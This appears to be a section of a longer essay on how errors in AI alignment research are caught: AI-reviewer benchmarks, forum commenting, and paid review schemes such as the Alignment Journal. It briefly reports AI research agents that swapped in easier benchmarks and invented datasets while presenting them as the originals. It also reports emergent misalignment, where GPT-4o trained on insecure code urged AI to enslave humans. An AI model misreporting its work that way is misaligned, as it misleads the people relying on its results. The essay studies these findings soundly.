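AI systems make it easy to repeat such tests with hundreds of errors. The early results are now mostly of historical interest. Liu and Shah (2023) put one error into each of 13 short computer science papers, and GPT-4 found seven of the errors. It did better when asked to look for errors than when asked for a review. On Shah's conference paper, GPT-4 consistently found one of the three errors, sometimes found the second with some steering, and never found the third.

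*FLAWS* is a benchmark of 713 papers with one planted error each. Xi and colleagues built it as follows:

1. GPT 5 or Gemini 2.5 Pro reads a paper accepted at ICML 2025, a machine-learning conference, and lists its main claims.
2. For each claim, the model rewrites one or more passages to introduce a conceptual error that undermines it. The error must be plausible, and a reader must be able to detect it from the text alone.
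3. The model discards errors that it judges too easy to find. A fresh copy of the model then searches for each remaining error, and the researchers discard every error that it finds.
4. The researchers turn the altered papers into PDFs and keep one error per paper.
5. Five models read each PDF and list up to ten passages that contain the most serious errors, with the worst first.

GPT 5 did best: its first choice was correct for 9 per cent of the papers, and one of its ten choices was correct for 39.1 per cent. The other four models scored between 19.8 and 35.2 per cent with ten choices. These rates are low by design, because step 3 removes every error that one strong model can find. Only about 5 per cent of the errors GPT 5 wrote remained after the last step.

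Xi and colleagues rank the models by error type but don't compare how often they catch each type. The filtering in step 3 offers some indirect evidence, because it records how many errors of each type the fresh copy found when it was told that somebody had broken a claim. Gemini found 61 per cent of errors in algorithms and proofs and 44 per cent of errors in assumptions. GPT 5 found 53 per cent and 63 per cent respectively. Each found about a third of incorrect or incomplete analyses. Inconsistent definitions, the category closest to an undefined term, seem to have been hard to find, since the two models together found 8 of 31, but the sample is small.

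The filter also shows how hard it is to judge what a reader will miss. In step 3, each model was supposed to keep only errors that an AI reviewer would find less than about 20 per cent of the time. The fresh copies then found roughly half of the errors that were kept. The copies knew that an error was there, which made the search easier and may explain much of the gap.

Step 2 requires every error to be detectable from the text, so the benchmark excludes any mistake that only observation could reveal. Its errors in assumptions therefore differ from hidden empirical assumptions, and even a perfect score would not test the main hypothesis about comment review.

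### Catch rates by type of error in 2026

Two benchmarks published in 2026 report catch rates by type of error. In *Benchmarking Agentic Review Systems*, Nguyen, Hao and colleagues (2026) planted errors in papers from eight fields, ranging from econometrics to genomics. The best system, OpenAIReview running on GPT-5.5, caught 71.6 per cent of the planted errors, compared with 59.8 per cent when GPT-5.5 reviewed the whole paper from a single prompt. OpenAIReview goes through a paper one passage at a time and keeps a running summary of the definitions, equations and claims so far, so it can detect when a symbol changes meaning many pages later.

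For *Auditing AI peer reviewers* (2026), Zubeldia, Bolliet and colleagues planted 357 errors in 15 astrophysics papers and 15 machine-learning papers. They made subtle, clear and blatant versions of each type of error. A subtle mathematical error might be a wrong sign on a minor term, while a blatant one might be an equation that sets a length equal to a time. The table gives their results for GPT-5.5 with long, detailed instructions and for OpenAIReview.

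| Test | Planted error | Catch rate |
|---|---|---|
| Nguyen and colleagues, eight fields | Flawed experimental design or analysis | 85% |
| | False claim | 83% |
| | Broken reasoning | 70% |
| | Small change to the mathematics | 47% |
| Zubeldia and colleagues, machine learning / astrophysics | Wrong or inconsistent number | 91% / 80% |
| | Mathematical error | 91% / 76% |
| | General problem, such as a contradiction | 84% / 73% |
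| | Misrepresented citation | 58% / 18% |

The error categories aren't comparable between the two tests. Small changes to the mathematics were the hardest type to detect in the first test, while mathematical errors were among the easiest in the second, perhaps because a third of them were blatant. Developers have released stronger models since these tests, so current detection rates are probably higher.

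The 85 per cent for experimental errors is weaker evidence than it looks against the idea that reading misses empirical problems, because the researchers planted each error by changing the words of the paper. The errors included reversed cause and effect, misread results and *p-hacking*, which means trying many analyses and reporting one that happens to look significant. A reader can catch these by noticing a misuse of evidence in the paper, without having to know how an experiment nobody has run would come out.

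Citation errors show more clearly what a reader can't detect from a single document. Checking whether a paper misrepresents a source usually means opening the source. Zubeldia and colleagues' system, Skepthical, has to download and read the cited papers, and it caught 47 per cent of the citation errors in astrophysics. No other system caught more than 27 per cent. One of them, the coding agent Claude Code, could also have downloaded the papers but never did, according to its records. In machine learning, where the models seemed to know the literature already, requiring them to fetch papers made no clear difference. Thornley's criticism of coherence arguments also depended on looking up sources, in his case theorems that other people had cited for years.

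### Missing text and false alarms

Litvak (2026), in *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?*, planted 100 errors in 10 psychology papers. His first set was too easy, and he found that making good errors required deleting text as well as inserting mistakes. In one paper, he removed the sentence explaining how the researchers had calculated their main measure. The best system, GPT-5.5, caught 71 errors for about 30 cents per paper, and all the systems together caught 93.

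The seven errors that every system missed were all deletions. In one case, Litvak had removed the statements that the researchers had registered their plans in advance and reported every measure they took. A careful reviewer would ask about unreported measures, but no system's output mentioned them.

A hidden empirical assumption is also unstated, so Litvak's result fits the hypothesis better than the high catch rates do. The match is only partial because psychologists have conventions about what a paper should disclose, and a reviewer who knows them can notice when a statement is missing. Reviewers have no such cue when an author never thought of an assumption. Seven misses are also too few to estimate a catch rate for omissions, and Litvak did not check all 100 errors by hand.

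Pooling reviewers' findings helped in both Litvak's test and the one by Nguyen and colleagues, where six models together caught 83.3 per cent of the errors and the best single model caught 71.6 per cent. Different models caught different errors, which gives some support to the idea that a post is checked better by many readers than by one. But neither test measured how many of the systems' other complaints were wrong, and pooling also combines the reviewers' false alarms.

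Zubeldia and colleagues measured false alarms by giving each AI reviewer the original papers without planted errors. Excluding two small, older-style systems, most had false-alarm rates below 10 per cent. But across the stronger systems, 30 per cent of complaints about mathematics were false for astrophysics papers and 67 per cent for machine-learning papers, compared with 3 per cent of complaints about general problems. A forum reader should therefore check an AI reviewer's objection to a proof before posting it in the comments.

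Authors sometimes dismiss correct objections. Nguyen and colleagues put OpenAIReview on a public website and used an AI model to sort the 283 comments that users had voted down. It classed 109 as false alarms and 63 as correct points that the author had dismissed. The rest were mostly nitpicks and unreasonable requests for detail. These figures cover only users who voted, and they voted on just 2.5 per cent of all comments.

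People and AI systems also look for different things. Nguyen and colleagues compared AI reviews of 70 machine-learning papers with the official human reviews. People wrote 39 per cent of all the comments but 80 per cent of those about novelty or the paper as a whole. The AI systems wrote more than their share of comments on experiments, claims and mathematics. At the AAAI-26 conference, every paper received an AI review. In a survey from the conference, summarised by the planned Alignment journal, 46.6 per cent of reviewers thought the AI had caught something that people would struggle to catch, and 49.4 per cent thought it had missed something that people would have caught. The journal intends to use AI to find mistakes that editors can check for themselves.

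These tests don't measure how often forum comments catch errors. An AI reviewer reads whatever the researchers give it and always writes a report, while forum readers may skip a post or not bother to post an objection that seems too obvious. AI models also wrote most of the planted errors, which may therefore be mistakes that other models tend to notice. The papers had proofs, data or references to check, while many alignment posts have few of these. The tests do show that an author can now find many visible errors before publishing, for less than a dollar and without waiting for a volunteer.

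### Reading against running

The alignment cases suggest that running something reveals faults that reading does not. Victor Basili and Richard Selby tested a version of this idea in *Comparing the Effectiveness of Software Testing Strategies* (1987). They asked 32 professional programmers and 42 advanced students to look for faults in short programs using three methods:

- *Code reading*: work out what each small piece of the program does, combine these into a description of the whole, and compare it with the specification. The reader never runs the program.
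- *Functional testing*: choose inputs from the specification, run the program and check its outputs, without looking at the code.
- *Structural testing*: read the code and choose inputs that make every statement run at least once.

The professionals found the most faults by reading, and they found them faster that way. Functional testing found the second most. In one group of students, reading and functional testing did equally well, and both did better than structural testing. In another group, the results of the three methods didn't differ.

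Readers found more *interface faults*, in which parts of a program pass each other the wrong information, while functional testers found more *control faults*, in which the program takes the wrong path for some input. Basili and Selby also asked participants to estimate what share of the faults they had found. The readers' estimates were the most accurate and the functional testers' the least.

Testing an argument doesn't always reveal more than reading it. Readers can see how two parts of an argument fit together without running an experiment, roughly as Bensinger did when he traced Barnett's terms through old texts. Testing a few cases can also give false confidence, as the search for a counterexample to Lorell's repaired theorem might have done.

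Reading code is only partly comparable to reading forum arguments. The code readers had a specification of what the program should do, and they had to write their own description of the program before comparing the two. Few people read a forum post that closely, and an argument about future AI comes with no specification. More importantly, a program's behaviour follows from its code, so a patient enough reader could predict every output. But no reader of Burns and colleagues' paper could have told from the text alone whether a language model represents the combination of "banana" and a positive review, because that depended on what the model had learned in training.

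The programmers were also doing assigned work. Basili and Selby measured which method finds more faults when people use it, but not how many volunteers would read 300 lines of somebody else's code.

More recently, Zubeldia and colleagues tested Claude Opus 4.7 as an AI reviewer, giving it the same detailed instructions with and without Claude Code, which let it write and run programs. In astrophysics, using Claude Code raised its catch rate from 79 to 91 per cent for numerical errors and from 55 to 71 per cent for mathematical ones. In machine learning, where there were fewer numbers and equations to check, Claude Code made no significant difference.

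When the researchers replaced the detailed instructions with a one-sentence request for a referee report, Claude Code read the astrophysics papers and replied without writing any scripts, even though it had the tools to do so. It caught 29 per cent of the errors, compared with 61 per cent under the detailed instructions. Some of that gap arose because the detailed instructions told it what to check.

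The sharpest contrast comes from two AI systems that carried out research on their own, which Luo and colleagues examined. As Shah described the work, one system picked easier benchmarks, and both made up their own datasets but reported the results as if they came from the original ones. The finished papers gave little sign of this. *Winning Reviews, Losing Discovery?* (2026) reports that audits using only the manuscript were right 53.7 per cent of the time, when guessing would have been right about half the time because the dataset was balanced. Audits that also used records of the work, such as code and logs, were right 81.5 per cent of the time.

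Checking the records is still a form of reading, so the important difference here is what the reader can access. The unused RE-Bench curve in *AI 2027* fits this, since someone found it only by opening the code. But even with the code, not every mismatch is easy to spot. *AI Agent Swarms as Researchers* describes another test in which automated checkers with access to execution logs found nearly all the planted failures in running the experiments, but fewer of the inconsistencies between paper and code.

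Luo and colleagues' audits can't show how often a volunteer would ask for the records, or how often an honest human author's write-up would differ from those records. The researchers had also induced some of the flawed cases.

### Predicting results before anyone has them

A reader could catch a hidden empirical assumption by predicting how an experiment would turn out and objecting to an argument that needs a different result. Shah and Marks both tried this. Shah was right about the bandit experiment, but Marks was wrong about the "banana" experiment.

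In *Predicting Empirical AI Research Outcomes with Language Models* (2025), Jiaxin Wen and colleagues took pairs of competing ideas from published papers, such as two methods for getting a model to ignore its safety training, and asked which had performed better on a set of benchmarks. The 25 human experts they recruited were right 48.9 per cent of the time on questions about language processing, which is about the same as chance.

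A system built on GPT-4.1 answered 64.4 per cent of the same questions correctly, and 77 per cent of the full test set of 1,585 pairs. Wen and colleagues had trained it on about 6,000 earlier pairs and let it look up related papers. OpenAI's o3, without that training, did no better than chance even when it could search the same literature. The trained system apparently benefited from a record of which ideas had worked before, which few individual researchers can remember.

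The experts' discouraging result probably understates what forum readers can do. The experts had to answer every question, while a commenter can wait for a post about something they know well. Both ideas in each pair had also seemed promising enough for somebody to test, whereas an alignment argument may depend on an assumption that is much easier to judge, such as the one behind CCS, which Roger and Emmons had good reason to doubt within months.

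In 2025 Jan Betley and colleagues tested whether other researchers would have expected one of their findings. They had trained GPT-4o to write code with security holes without telling the user, and it then gave malicious answers to questions unrelated to code, such as recommending that AI should enslave humans. They called this *emergent misalignment*. Before announcing it, they showed other researchers a long list of possible experimental results that included the real ones, and asked how surprising each would be. The researchers rated the real results as highly surprising.

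Asking beforehand was a good precaution, because people who know a result tend to remember having expected it. The mixed list also kept respondents from guessing which result was real just because someone was asking about it. The survey shows that a widely shared expectation about how narrowly training affects a model was wrong, and reading alone had not corrected it.

The survey is weak evidence about experts' foresight in general. Researchers are most likely to run such surveys when a result has surprised them too, so a collection of them would make experts look worse than they are. Rating a result as surprising also takes only a few seconds. A commenter who had spent an afternoon on the question might have predicted the result better, or at least named the assumption that the experiment later refuted.

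The economists Stefano DellaVigna and Devin Pope showed in *Predicting Experimental Results: Who Knows What?* (2018) that experts can predict experiments fairly well in some conditions. Almost 10,000 people recruited online spent ten minutes pressing two keys in turn to earn points. Different groups had different incentives, such as a payment per hundred points, a donation to charity or a comparison with other people's scores. The economists gave 208 academics the results for three of the payments and asked them to predict the average score under 15 other incentives.

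The academics' average forecast was close to the actual results and more accurate than 96 per cent of their individual forecasts. As a group, the academics made smaller errors than non-experts, but they were no better at ranking the incentives.

The task was fairly easy because economists and psychologists had studied similar incentives for decades, and the three known results gave forecasters a rough idea of what scores to expect. Someone predicting in 2022 what a new method would find inside a language model had neither kind of evidence. The gap between this study's results and Wen's may therefore be due more to differences in the questions than in the experts.

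Averaging also requires everyone to give a number independently. A comment thread collects opinions from the few people who choose to write, most of whom have seen what the others wrote. Karma isn't a substitute for an average forecast, and giving established users more voting power might not make it a better predictor. In DellaVigna and Pope's experiment, forecasters with more citations or a higher academic rank were no more accurate than the rest.

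## How much expert review forum posts get, and proposals to add more

Unlike the participants in those experiments, forum readers are not assigned what to read, so how closely anyone checks a post depends on who happens to see it and how much time they have. The evidence is mostly forum members' accounts of their own habits, plus records of several attempts to organise better review.

### Who reads the posts

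In a discussion about how to review alignment work from 2018, Shah counted the people from major research groups who took part in the Alignment Forum. He was then at the Center for Human-Compatible AI in Berkeley, which had about ten graduate students as well as professors and engineers, and he considered only himself and one other person there to be participants. He named one participant from OpenAI's safety team, Paul Christiano, though the team probably had more than ten members, and one from DeepMind. The count is old, and researchers from Google DeepMind and Anthropic have since argued about probes, neurons and shutdown on the forums. But for several years, most of the specialists who could have checked a post on machine learning didn't take part.

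Shah later said he didn't think the comments were very good at dealing with the details of posts, and he thought typical commenters knew too little machine learning to judge the details of a paper. He expected that if the same people wrote formal reviews, they would repeat familiar disagreements about whether the work was worth doing. Buck Shlegeris of Redwood Research said he felt much the same about a review process on the Alignment Forum.

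Another participant in that discussion said a reviewer can judge whether research matters and look for flaws in how it was done. They thought academic referees do both, while forum commenters mostly do the first. A long thread by experts can therefore leave the argument untested. For example, a commenter might explain at length why interpretability won't prevent a catastrophe without noticing that a probe has learned the wrong feature.

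These are impressions, though Shah had more experience than most. He had written several technical reviews as comments in the previous six months, and guessed that they were worth little to anyone except the authors. He may have been too pessimistic, since his objection to the bandit post led a reader and the curator to revise what they had written.

Work can also go almost unread on the forum. One doctoral student in AI safety proved in a paper at a leading AI theory conference that a certain kind of agent would not try to kill everyone if one of its settings was high enough. His Alignment Forum post about it had 22 upvotes and one comment. He was complaining about how his own work was received, and others disputed his account. His description of how threads end is harder to dispute. He said that when an author and a commenter are still arguing six replies down, the post stays as it is and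 hardly anyone reads the argument.

### Feedback in private

Some checking happens before a post appears, and it can involve more specialists than most comment threads attract. Hubinger, who posts as evhub, thanked 19 people, including Marks, Roger, Lindsey and Olah, for discussions, comments and feedback on *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem* (evhub, 2025). He had adapted the post from a document for colleagues at Anthropic.

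Shah also did much of his reviewing privately. The work he was most optimistic about usually came out as papers, and he sent comments directly to the authors. He estimated that making those comments public would take perhaps ten times as much effort, because he would have to write for readers with very different backgrounds and would hold himself to a higher standard.

Some researchers conclude that the field gets enough review, because authors send drafts to their real peers and the forum adds more feedback, most of which outsiders don't see. Sebastian Farquhar, whose team later tested CCS, thought this unlikely. He expected authors to ask for too little criticism from people who think differently from them, because it is uncomfortable to receive and takes effort to use. He also expected people to give too little careful criticism, because it takes effort to write.

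His argument matters most for conceptual ambiguity. Close colleagues who read an author's draft probably use words the same way the author does. They may be good at spotting a wrong equation and still read "human values" exactly as the author does. Private readers can try an experiment or run the code, but they are doing a favour, and the author may have asked only whether the argument seems right.

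### Reviews on request

In *Reviews for the Alignment Forum*, Shimi, Collman and Perret set out to review forum posts to learn what peer review for alignment would look like. Before the first two reviews, they asked which posts people wanted reviewed. They published their reviews on the forum, where other researchers could reply.

One reader worried that this would discourage authors. Researchers use the forum to share unfinished ideas, and some, including highly accomplished ones, already hesitated to post because they feared for their reputations. The reader added that an author's friends will read a review on the forum, unlike one on OpenReview, where many AI conferences publish their reviews. The reader wanted reviewers to ask permission first. A member of the team agreed that reviewers should at least notify authors, but thought anyone publishing on an open research forum would value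 a thoughtful review.

An arrangement like this can help catch errors that are visible in the text but that no one has bothered to look for, because a reviewer who has promised a report has to read the whole post, including the definitions. It doesn't make hidden empirical assumptions any easier to find, and because it was a volunteer effort, no one was paid to spend a week checking a proof.

Shah had a more basic doubt, that forum reviewers could fix confused work only if they reasoned better than the authors, which he didn't expect. A commenter replied that reviewers only need to make different mistakes from the authors. Shah accepted the correction but still didn't expect reviewers to catch much. The commenter's point fits the tests with planted errors, in which several AI models together caught more than the best one alone. It is also a reason to choose reviewers from outside the author's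 circle, although a specialist in abstract theories of agency may have little to say about the details of an interpretability experiment.

Shah had also warned in the earlier discussion that a public ranking could mislead newcomers. He saw two camps in alignment research, one close to MIRI's way of thinking and one containing nearly everyone else, and he thought neither could explain well why the other's work was useful. He said that letting one camp rate the other would be like asking biologists which physics papers to publish. Someone objected that readers can judge ideas on their merits and that Shah could offer counterarguments. Shah replied that doing so took a long time and that many more people would read the ranking than the arguments beneath it.

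### The yearly LessWrong Review

In LessWrong's own review, users nominate posts from an earlier year, write reviews of them and vote on which have lasting value. A post becomes eligible at the end of the year after publication, so it waits about 12 to 23 months.

The delay makes the review a poor way to catch a faulty proof. Gillen and Harwood refuted the resampling theorem about two months after it appeared, and a reviewer who waited for the review would have started more than a year later. A LessWrong administrator said that detailed reviews are probably most useful soon after publication, and broad ones about two years later. The administrator still wanted someone to have examined all the fiddly parts of a post by the time the site honoured it for its long-term value, and said this had sometimes happened in a private document before publication.

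The delay helps reviewers catch hidden empirical assumptions, because people have had time to run experiments. A reviewer looking back at CCS at the end of 2023, for example, could have used a year of criticism and new experiments. The review doesn't pay anyone to produce such evidence, but it gives people a reason to return to a post once it exists.

Review has led to some reassessment. For example, Davis gave a lower score to the post against counting arguments, and Herd gave Barnett's post on human values a mixed review. Neither is an accepted correction, because Davis was a voter rather than the post's author, and Herd mainly criticised how Barnett's post was written.

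The vote is about lasting value, which depends only partly on correctness. A post can deserve a place in the year's top fifty because it started a useful debate, even if its own argument failed. A prediction market gave evhub's 2025 post, which had 416 karma and 100 comments, a 25 per cent chance of finishing in that year's top fifty.

Shah wasn't enthusiastic when the site considered extending the review to more alignment work. He predicted that the reviews would handle details as badly as the comments did. An administrator found this self-defeating, arguing that experienced researchers who thought the forum's reasoning was poor presumably believed they could write better reviews themselves. Shah replied that he did write such reviews, as comments and private notes to authors.

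### Whether a journal would have caught the faults in AI 2027

The argument became more concrete in June 2025, after titotal's critique of the AI 2027 forecasting model. Tyler Cowen, an economist at George Mason University, called the critique excellent. He had said for years that "AI doom talk needs traditional peer review and formal modeling", and he thought the episode proved him right.

Mowshowitz thought it proved the opposite. A physicist had worked through the code, shown the authors a draft, published his own calculations and received a reply. "This is the peer! This is the review!" Mowshowitz wrote. He considered traditional peer review completely broken. His view fits an old internet rule that the quickest way to get a right answer is to post a wrong one.

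The forecast also had many readers before publication. Oliver Habryka, who runs LessWrong and had helped with AI 2027, said he had never seen a large writing project ask for so much feedback. Dozens of people, perhaps hundreds, had commented on dozens of drafts. When someone asked whether any of them had noticed that the model was nearly insensitive to its starting point, Habryka didn't know.

Lifland said the timelines model had received far fewer reviews than the story. The team sent the model's write-up to everyone who saw the later drafts of the story, but he thought almost none of them looked at it. The team also asked a few people, mostly professional forecasters, to review the forecast specifically, but mainly wanted them to estimate the model's inputs and didn't ask about its structure. Nobody raised titotal's criticisms. Lifland estimated that the model had taken about 5 per cent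 as much effort as the story, which the team considered more valuable.

So the number of reviewers is weak evidence that anyone checked a particular calculation. Hundreds of people could have commented on the story while almost nobody read the part with the equations. A journal would have helped if its editor had asked someone to check whether the model in the appendix made sense. Cowen's other demand, for formal modelling, wouldn't have helped, because the forecasters already had a formal model that few people had examined.

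Mowshowitz's kind of review also depends on a work's popularity. titotal had been content to ignore AI 2027 and wait for its predictions to fail, but changed course when the story kept spreading and a video about it got millions of views. Mowshowitz concluded from this that authors must attract views before they get peer review. That may be a sensible way for volunteers to choose what to read, but it leaves equally flawed, obscure forecasts unchecked, and the review comes after most of the audience has moved on.

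A commenter who defended journals stressed that, before publication, an independent editor can choose reviewers, let them stay anonymous, and decide whether the authors' changes are good enough. On a forum, authors can choose which objections to answer, so nobody could make the forecasters address titotal's point about the research bonus. The commenter added that publishing in a journal doesn't stop anyone from writing a critique like titotal's later.

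But journal referees often don't check the working either. The Unjournal, which commissions public evaluations of research in economics and related fields, arranged one for a published paper on AI and economic growth. The economist Philip Trammell found that the last step in the proof of one of the paper's central results didn't follow. According to the published discussion of the case, referees and colleagues rarely check the mathematics in each other's papers. A referee for AI 2027 might have read the appendix without opening the code, and would then have missed that the simulation never used the fitted RE-Bench curve.

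### Paying reviewers

Farquhar proposed a journal that would pay for thorough reviews. He wanted it to turn down unsuitable papers within a week and return first reviews within two weeks, at a time when four months counted as fast at existing journals and conferences. He said those venues also had few reviewers who knew alignment, and that many alignment researchers had never learned to write the kind of paper that machine-learning conferences accept. In his ideal version, people would bet on a paper's eventual impact, and the journal would give more weight to reviews by people who had bet correctly.

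One commenter thought a separate journal would divide researchers' attention and preferred paying for good reviews on LessWrong and the Alignment Forum. Farquhar sympathised but didn't think a new venue would be very hard to set up. He had once worked on a more ambitious attempt to change OpenReview, which failed because the software grew complicated faster than the team could build it.

The first real trial came from ILIAD, a conference series on the mathematical side of alignment. About 120 people attended the first conference in Berkeley in 2024. In *Proceedings of ILIAD*, Gietelink Oldenziel and Riedel (2025) reported that the first issue contained nine papers and took more than eight months, which they called "silly". They had assigned two reviews at random to each person who submitted a paper, so people often reviewed work outside their expertise. It was also hard to apply a consistent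 standard. They were satisfied with the number and general quality of submissions and decided to continue.

A journal that assigns reviewers at random loses much of what it is supposed to add, because a reviewer from another speciality may read every page and still be unable to tell whether a step is valid. On a forum, a proof may at least attract someone who cares about it, as the resampling theorem did.

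For the second issue, connected with the 2025 conference, the organisers offered about $200 for a useful review, about $400 for an excellent one, and another $100 to the reviewer who wrote a *reviewer abstract*. This short public guide to the paper and its weaknesses appears beside the authors' abstract. The Alignment Journal, which grew out of this work, put the total at about $850 per paper. First reports arrived promptly, but reviewers were slow to answer authors after the conference, perhaps because the payment depended only on the review. Authors and reviewers rarely fought over the reviewer abstracts, though the organisers had feared they might.

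Three of these abstracts are public, and they identify the limits of a paper's results, which comment threads often fail to do. Abram Demski's paper examines when an agent that follows a particular decision theory would choose not to modify itself. His reviewer, Daniel Herrmann, warned that the theorems rely on strong assumptions, including that different instances of an agent can recognise each other and coordinate. Another paper models how general abilities appear as AI models grow. Its reviewer, Rif Saurous, pointed out that nothing in the paper's model learns and that nobody yet knows which parameter values are realistic.

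Readers see those warnings first, and learn which assumptions an experiment has yet to test. A commenter could write the same thing, but it might appear far down the thread. The organisers chose these three examples to show the idea at its best, so we can't tell from them how often reviewers missed an assumption. The payments didn't specifically reward checking a proof or running code, though the editor might judge a review that did either to be excellent.

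### The Alignment Journal

In March 2026 the organisers announced a permanent journal, the Alignment Journal. They said that feedback on the forums is "extremely uneven and illegible", and that all but the most popular work often lacks deep expert review. Experts also get little professional credit for a comment, however good it is. The journal planned to offer them money and a signed reviewer abstract, and to let researchers nominate themselves to review papers that interested them.

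The organisers expected to pay roughly $500 to $2,000 per review. As a starting point, they suggested the following scale:

- $100, plus $20 for each page outside the appendices
- double that for an excellent review
- $100 for every week before a four-week deadline
- $300 for writing the reviewer abstract

A standard review of a 20-page paper would earn $600 if delivered a week early, and an excellent one would earn $1,500 if delivered two weeks early with the abstract.

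If a 20-page paper took a reviewer 20 hours, about what Gillen and Harwood spent before finding the flaw in the resampling proof, the basic fee of $500 would come to $25 an hour. Commenters get nothing. But a reviewer who spent only an afternoon on the paper would also get $500, unless the editor noticed the difference and doubled the fee for the longer review. The fee is based on a page count that doesn't cover code or appendices, where authors often put their proofs and where the AI 2027 team put its forecasting model. The organisers said they might adjust the page count for unusual cases.

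The Alignment Journal's acceptance criteria require proofs to be true, arguments to be sound, and serious caveats to appear prominently, for example in the abstract. A conceptual argument must also be "precise enough to be wrong", a rule aimed at undefined terms. An author can ignore forum readers who ask for a definition of "corrigible", but an editor can refuse to publish the paper until it includes one. The journal also intends to recruit reviewers widely, and those from neighbouring fields may catch ambiguities that alignment researchers no longer notice.

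The journal will do less to catch hidden empirical assumptions. Submissions have to make a claim that would still matter if any particular model or dataset disappeared, and experiments are welcome mainly as tests of such claims. The journal encourages authors to share code and data but doesn't require it. When they don't, reviewers should note this in the reviewer abstract. In March a team member said they had no plans yet to accept replications of empirical work. The later criteria do welcome refutations, counterexamples and failed attempts to formalise an idea, so the journal could formally publish results like Gillen and Harwood's.

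AI tools may take over some of the checking. The Alignment Journal considered buying specialised AI reports at about $30 each and showing them to reviewers only after the reviewers had submitted their own, so that one AI report wouldn't influence every review. An AI report would cost far less than another expert and could catch slips in the mathematics, though a reviewer would still have to identify the false alarms.

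Most forum posts will never go through this process. Authors normally have to put a manuscript in a recognised preprint archive before they submit it, and the editors will reject position essays without a strong technical or conceptual contribution. The review discussion is confidential. If authors can't agree with the reviewers on the wording of the reviewer abstract, they may withdraw the paper, and the journal then publishes neither the paper nor the abstract. Reviewers may post their own comments elsewhere, but if they don't, readers of the preprint won't learn what they found, whereas a refutation in a comment thread stays under the post.

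MacKinlay, Murfet and colleagues (2026) announced in *The Alignment Journal* on 22 October that anyone could now submit papers to it. The journal has eight senior editors, and its seven advisers include Christiano and Irving, who proposed AI debate. Its home page listed four papers under review and none published. The four papers needed nine reviewers in total and had three. One, which extends an earlier theorem by dropping two of its assumptions, had one of the two reviewers it needed. Two others, both built around mathematical results, had none.
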